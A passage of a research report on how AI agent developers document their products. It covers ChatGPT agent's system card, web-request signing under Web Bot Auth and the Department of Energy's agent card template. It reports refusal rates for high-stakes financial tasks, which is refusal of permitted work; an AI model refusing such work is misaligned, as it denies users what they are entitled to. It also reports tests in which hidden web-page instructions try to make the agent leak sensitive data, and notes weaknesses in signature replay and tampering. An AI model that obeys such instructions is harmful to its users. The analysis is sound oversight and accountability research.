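A filled field can still leave out important information. Perplexity publishes the names its web bots use, which counts as disclosure, but Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, reported undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic names to avoid blocks. Filled entries in the index also average only 14 words, which is enough for a release date but far too few to explain how someone tested an agent, on which tasks and with what result.

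"Safety-washing" fairly describes what the public can see of some companies, though it is unproven as a claim about their motives. The motive may not matter much to buyers, because an unpublished test is as useless to them as one that never happened. It matters more for deciding what to do about the problem, because a company that keeps its results private could publish them quickly, perhaps with sensitive details removed, whereas one that never tested its agent would have to run the tests first.

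The index could separate these cases if developers had to choose between "tested and published", "tested but not published" and "not tested". Staufer and colleagues think that voluntary reporting has not been enough and that structured requirements may be needed. This requirement would be easy to meet and would make it easier to hold a company accountable later for a false answer. It would also have to cover methods and results, because if regulators only counted filled fields, HubSpot would get as much credit for naming a testing firm as for publishing what the firm found.

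## Which fields developers had adopted by late 2026

The 2025 AI Agent Index records what outside researchers could find out about 30 products, but not whether developers published that information because someone had proposed a field for it. This section distinguishes *named adoption*, in which a developer uses a published proposal and says so, from *independent disclosure*, in which a developer publishes the same information without referring to a proposal.

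Adoption should be easiest to find in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffold, gave the product its own system card, and at the end of 2025 was the only developer in the index with a product that signed its web requests. A field missing from ChatGPT agent's documentation is probably missing for many other products too, but other developers may not fill in every field that OpenAI does.

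### ChatGPT agent, field by field

Two OpenAI documents contain most of the relevant information. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, released with the product on 17 July 2025, has a section on the risks specific to the product. *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* is a help page for website operators who want to let the agent in.

| Field | What OpenAI discloses | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
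| Tool access | A visual browser, a terminal, and connections to apps such as Google Drive; narrow limits on what the terminal can fetch from the internet | OpenAI, system card | Independent disclosure |
| Environment | A remote browser and a terminal with limited network access; some websites blocked | OpenAI, system card | Independent disclosure |
| Autonomy | The kinds of action that make the agent stop and ask, but no grade in the risk section | OpenAI, system card | Partial independent disclosure |
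| Oversight | Confirmations, a supervised mode, and test results for the confirmations | OpenAI, system card | Independent disclosure |
| Identifiers | A digital signature on the browser's web requests | OpenAI, help page | Named adoption of an internet standard |
| Activity logs | Automated and human review for abuse, but nothing in the risk section or on the help page about what OpenAI stores or for how long | OpenAI, system card | No disclosure in either place |

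The only adoption named is of an engineering standard. None of the academic proposals for agent cards, agent IDs or autonomy certificates appears in the risk section or on the help page. Calling the other entries "independent" slightly overstates the case. Shavit and colleagues wrote their 2023 white paper at OpenAI, and it recommended automatic monitoring and approval for consequential actions, both of which ChatGPT agent has. The risk section doesn't mention the white paper, so readers can't tell from the card whether the paper influenced the product or OpenAI arrived at the same measures separately.

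The entry on tools is more precise than most of those in the first AI Agent Index. At launch, OpenAI restricted the terminal's network access to downloading images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones. A terminal with open network access could send a user's files anywhere. The index's 33-field card had no prompt for limits on a single tool's permissions.

OpenAI also tested how well the model resists instructions hidden in web pages. In one set of tests, the attack tried to make the agent fetch sensitive information and leak it. ChatGPT agent resisted in 67% of cases, compared with 75% for the later of two versions of its predecessor, Operator. When the sensitive information was already in the conversation, ChatGPT agent resisted in 78% of cases. These figures are for the model without the monitors and filters around it, so the finished product presumably does better.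 A company would still need results like these before giving its research assistant access to both a shared folder and the open web, and a model card written before the model had a browser couldn't include them.

For oversight, OpenAI trained the agent to ask the user before it finalizes an action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. In sensitive places, such as an email or bank account, a "Watch Mode" pauses the agent whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. The card includes measurements of how reliably the agent asks:

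| Test | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Asks before a relevant action | 91.0% |
| Asks before changing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100.0% |
| Asks before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% |
| Asks before completing a financial transaction | 100.0% |
| Avoids sharing sensitive data by mistake | 8 of 8 manual tests |

OpenAI notes that 91% is an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The results table omits the number of cases behind the percentages, which makes "100.0%" hard to interpret. Eight passes out of eight, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 100%.

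These tests measure whether an agent recognizes that an action needs approval, which earlier templates left deployers to guess. They don't measure whether users review what they approve, so the score for financial transactions would stay at 100% even if a user confirmed every purchase without reading. The risk section also has no entry on how long a confirmation lasts, or on what happens to a half-finished task when the user stops the agent.

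Autonomy is harder to work out from the card. An agent that does the work itself and asks before consequential actions resembles L4 on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues. But the user can correct or redirect ChatGPT agent when it asks, which is closer to L3, and Feng and colleagues placed Operator at L2. On the AI Agent Index website, Staufer and colleagues list ChatGPT Agent among the chat agents, which they put at L1 to L3. Readers could reasonably arrive at any of three levels, so the developer still needs to state a level and name the scale, even if the card describes the confirmations well.

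### A card for a product that has since changed

OpenAI described several safeguards in the card as applying "at launch", including switching off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that a malicious page couldn't extract stored information. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page, which describes the product at the end of 2025, lists access to chat history and stored memories. Either OpenAI had turned memory on by then, or the researchers had taken the entry from general ChatGPT documentation. A changelog of the kind that Gilbert and colleagues wanted in Reward Reports would show whether OpenAI had made the change.

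The product has since changed more drastically. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the launch announcement, is now marked as outdated. The help page on signatures covers a browser inside a newer product, ChatGPT Work, which can't sign in to websites or complete payments at launch. The system card describes confirmations and Watch Mode for those same actions. Anyone relying on the 2025 card to understand the newer browser would therefore overestimate what it can do and read about safeguards for actions it can't take.

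The sentence about that limit on signing in and paying is probably the most important one on the help page for someone assessing the agent. It comes at the end of a passage about the settings of one security company's product, where a purchasing manager is unlikely to look for it.

The security companies Akamai and HUMAN also still recognize the new browser under its old name, ChatGPT Agent. At Cloudflare, a site operator has to search for "ChatGPT Operator", a product that OpenAI had scheduled for retirement in August 2025. Keeping the old names lets site operators' existing rules go on working, but a supplier who looked up the documentation for the name in its firewall could read about a product two generations old.

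### How ChatGPT signs a web request

Websites have traditionally recognized bots by their internet addresses or by the user-agent string, a line of text in which a visiting program names itself. In *OpenAI Use Case*, slides for an IETF meeting, Panero gives OpenAI's objections to recognizing ChatGPT agent by its addresses or by a non-standard header, an extra label that a bot adds to its requests. Lists of addresses change often, and anyone can fake such a header.

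OpenAI instead uses HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the IETF published in February 2024 as RFC 9421. A newer scheme called Web Bot Auth adapts it for bots. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, recorded what this looks like in practice by telling the agent to visit a page on his own website that logged every request. With the details he captured, the procedure runs as follows:

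1. OpenAI keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key in a directory at a fixed address on ChatGPT's domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software assembles a short text from parts of the request. In Willison's capture these were the website's domain, the method (a request to read a page), the page's path, and a header called `Signature-Agent`, which names ChatGPT's domain. The software adds the time, an expiry time one hour later, the ID of the key, and a nonce, which is a random string for a single use.
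3. The software signs this text with the private key and sends the result in the `Signature` header. A third header, `Signature-Input`, lists what it signed and in what order.
4. The website reads `Signature-Agent`, downloads the directory or uses a saved copy, and picks the public key with the matching ID.
5. The website rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If someone has changed the path on the way, or signed with a different key, the check fails.
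6. The website then applies its own rules, and may allow, slow down or block the request.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong because both sides have to produce exactly the same text. SeatGeek, a ticket seller, wrote its own check for ChatGPT agent and lists errors to avoid, such as including a web address's query in the path, duplicating quotation marks, or assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. Its engineers found mismatches by running real requests through Cloudflare's reference software and comparing the results. OpenAI says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and the hosting company Vercel all verify the signatures automatically, which lets many sites skip this work.

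A signature protects only the parts of the request that it covers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the September 2026 draft of Web Bot Auth, requires a signature to cover at least the website's domain and the `Signature-Agent` entry. Anyone who intercepted a request with only this minimum coverage could reuse its signature for any other page on the same site until it expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. OpenAI's signature in Willison's capture was harder to reuse because it also covered the method and path, lasted an hour, and had a nonce that lets a website reject a second use.

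The signature in that capture doesn't cover the body of the request, where the details of an order would normally be. This didn't matter in Willison's test, where the agent only read a page. But if an agent signed an order for paper in the same way, somebody with access to the request could change 40 boxes to 400 and the signature would still be valid. An encrypted connection prevents most outsiders from doing this, but not a company that decrypts traffic for the website. Meunier and Major allow an agent to cover the body by adding a digest of it, but they don't require this because most automated requests only read pages.

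### What the signature identifies

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key from ChatGPT's directory signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. The identifier is the directory's address, so every request signed under that address has the same identifier.

ChatGPT agent's signature doesn't identify an instance in the sense Chan and colleagues proposed. SeatGeek's code contains the same key ID that Willison recorded, which suggests that OpenAI used one key for many sessions. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. A website can therefore learn that a user is behind the request, but not which one.

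Suppose a company ran twenty purchasing agents on a service that signed requests as ChatGPT does, and one agent placed the same paper order six times overnight. The supplier could prove that all six orders came through that service, but it couldn't tell whether one agent had placed them all or six agents had placed one each, because the service would sign every order with the same key and give each a different nonce.

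The nonce could still help an investigation. If the service stored each nonce with the session that produced it, the supplier could submit the six sets of headers and ask which agent had sent them. This would provide much of the benefit of an instance ID without exposing an ID that others could use to track the agent across the web. But it works only if the service keeps such a record and answers outside requests, and OpenAI's help page doesn't mention either.

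The supplier would also have to keep its own records. Meunier and Major note that site operators today search their logs for an internet address and a user-agent string. In Willison's capture, the user-agent string matched an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, although another header indicated Linux. A supplier that had stored only the string would have a record that looked like an ordinary customer's. A supplier that had also saved the signature might still be unable to check it months later, because expired keys are supposed to be removed from the directory. The safest course is to check each signature when the request arrives and log the result.

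Most web traffic is unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature doesn't show whether the visitor is a person, a bot or someone avoiding detection. So the scheme helps a website recognize only those agents whose operators choose to identify them.

The identifier is coarse partly by design. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, since websites could use the key to track that person, and they leave delegation out of the protocol. An operator that wants websites to tell two of its agents apart should give them separate keys and separate directories. Our company could do this for all twenty of its agents if it ran them itself. Its keys would then work much like the instance IDs of 2024, but would not link an agent to the agents it created.

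In early 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested that an identifier could go in the header of a web request, where OpenAI later put it. There is no sign that their suggestion led to OpenAI's choice. The September draft cites internet standards, other drafts and security guidance, but none of the papers on agent identifiers. One of the drafts it cites proposes a "Signature Agent card", which adds to the existing meanings of "agent card".

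Web Bot Auth isn't finished. OpenAI began signing requests at an earlier stage of the scheme, and its help page shows a form of the `Signature-Agent` header that the September draft no longer allows new signers to use, although websites may still accept it. Two people, one at Cloudflare and one at Google, wrote the draft. This suggests that the scheme has support beyond OpenAI, but it doesn't show that Google's agents sign their requests.

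### The Department of Energy's template

The most ambitious attempt to put agent cards into routine use comes from a government department. The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, and has written card templates for the data, models, agents and tools that its laboratories share. DOE's *Transformational AI and Data* describes the agent card as a way for people and other agents to decide whether an agent suits a task and how to integrate it safely. DOE gives a second, overlapping list of its contents in guidance on documenting AI workflows. Together they cover the six fields like this:

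| Field | Related entries in DOE's agent card |
|---|---|
| Tool access | Skills, tools and side effects |
| Environment | Runtime details |
| Autonomy | None listed |
| Oversight | Human oversight |
| Identifiers | The provider and authentication requirements, but nothing listed for an instance |
| Activity logs | None listed |

Both lists are summaries, so the template may include more under each heading. Other entries cover inputs and outputs, memory, intended uses, limitations, risk and evaluation.

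"Side effects" is the most useful of these fields. A tools field for the purchasing agent could truthfully contain "supplier ordering system", but a reader would learn very little about consequences from that. Under side effects, the author would have to write that the agent places binding orders and spends the company's money. For a laboratory agent, the author might write that it starts an experiment or uses up hours on a supercomputer.

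The cards come from ModCon, a consortium of 17 DOE laboratories with industry and university partners. According to DOE's *What is ModCon?* (2026), slides from a public meeting that April, the team responsible for good practice in scientific workflows designed the model and agent cards with the people who run the program's cloud platform, agent software and data standards. Those people have to make the cards work in their own systems, so the template is more likely to be used than one published by an outside researcher.

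DOE reported in the slides that the team had assembled and curated more than 330 cards on over 30 topics. This figure combines model cards with agent cards and includes models and agents from outside the department, so it isn't directly comparable to the 67 in the first AI Agent Index. The number of agent cards could be 200 or 20. The two categories also overlap, since the model card template from DOE (2026) includes "agent" as an option in its tag for the type of system. The word "assembled" leaves it unclear whether the agents' own developers wrote the cards.

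DOE is building a search tool, the AI Discovery Engine, that already draws on about 300 of the cards. A scientist describes a problem in ordinary language, and the tool proposes a combination of models and agents. Grisham (2026), a co-leader of the program's data team, expects every component of the platform to have a card eventually, including the computers. Laboratories have a reason to write cards, because the tool is unlikely to suggest an agent that lacks one. Errors in the cards also matter more, because the tool might assign an agent to the wrong job based on an outdated card that a person might have caught.

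Neither list mentions activity logs, but Grisham's plans for the platform include similar records. The platform could store agents' reasoning and results, the context people gave them, and data on how the computers ran. The stated purpose is to improve later reasoning and refine the models, but the records could also help an investigator if there were suitable rules on retention and access. Grisham lists the difference between human and agent access to data as one of the problems the program still has to solve.

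DOE's agent card is much less developed than its data card. *Contribute to a FAIR, Machine-Actionable Web of Science* lists only a template for agents, but for data cards it also lists a technical report, a formal schema, a program to validate completed cards, and software that fills in the template by inspecting the data. *Agent Card Template*, the page where people get the template, calls the agent card the basic unit of documentation for agents and says more documentation is "coming soon". Its note on examples tells readers to check that they have the latest version of the *model* card, presumably because somebody copied the text from the model card's page.

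DOE also asks less of people who build agents than of people who produce data. Every dataset in the program "should" have a data card. According to the April slides, proposals from research teams that applied for funding in 2026 *can* produce model or agent cards, where relevant and authorized.

DOE doesn't credit any of the academic agent cards in its descriptions of the template, so by the same test the template counts as an independent effort. Because it is a public agency's form for its own research program, it isn't evidence that any company has adopted the fields.

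### Why developers fill in some fields and not others

Cost is the most obvious explanation for the gaps, but writing the card is probably a small part of the cost. An agent card would take longer to write than the model cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment, which took 40 minutes, but hardly long enough to deter a company that can build a web-browsing agent. Testing and keeping the card accurate as the product changes are more expensive. OpenAI, for example, replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent after about six months and has since moved on from that product too.

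Automation could reduce the work of updating documentation. One of DOE's ModCon teams is developing a "fingerprinting agent", which would use language models to turn a model's source code, design notes and sample outputs into a structured file for other software to use. Similar software could probably keep an agent's list of tools and permissions up to date, but it couldn't determine from the source code that the finance manager's deputy is allowed to stop the purchasing agent on weekends.

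Security is a better reason for leaving out some details. OpenAI had outside firms attack ChatGPT agent with hidden instructions, and withheld the specific attacks and resulting fixes to avoid providing "a roadmap for future attackers". It also says the card lists only some of its defenses. This is reasonable, and OpenAI still published the success rates, which shows that a developer can report how well a safeguard works without explaining how to defeat it. The argument is much weaker for the fields that are actually missing, because an attacker gains little from knowing that an agent operates at L3 or that its operator keeps logs for 90 days. A very short retention period might tempt someone to wait until the evidence is gone, but customers have good reason to want to know about it for the same reason.

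Neither trade secrets nor embarrassment fully explains the gaps in developers' documentation. The prompts, the scaffold and the exact rules of a monitor can be valuable, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues made the architecture optional in their card for this reason. But users see most of an agent's tools and approval requests, so a competitor can learn about them by opening an account. OpenAI also published an unflattering comparison, in which ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, in 89% of tests, while the later version of Operator had refused in 98%.

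The lack of a common template does more damage. DOE has now added its own agent card to the seven or more documents that already had that name. NVIDIA has a template for a smaller unit, the skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular job. The template has fields for side effects, the version and any expected human review, and it links the card to the security scan and the exact release that reviewers examined. Such a link would have prevented much of the confusion over ChatGPT agent's changing features. But an agent with ten skills could have a good card for each and no document about what the skills can do together, a problem *FactSheets* identified in 2018. A developer can't be sure which of these forms, if any, its customers will ask for.

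Who benefits from each field may best explain which ones developers adopted. OpenAI signs its requests because websites may block its browser if they can't recognize it, and the help page describes the signature to site operators as a way to avoid blocking legitimate visits. The developer does the work and gets a product that works on more websites. Confirmations before purchases also help sell an agent, since few people would give their credit card to one that didn't ask. DOE's cards make a laboratory's agent easier to find. A statement about log retention mainly benefits people who aren't the developer's customers, such as a supplier with a disputed order, and they can't block the agent because the statement is missing.

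This explanation fits only a few cases, and other developers' documents could contradict it. It implies that a better template alone would do little to get the missing fields filled in. Chan and colleagues expected demand for identifiers to come from governments and from services that agents need to use, and signatures have spread in roughly that way, through the companies that protect websites. If banks or large suppliers refused an agent's orders unless its documentation gave a log retention period and named a person who can stop it, deployers would have the same kind of reason to fill in those fields.
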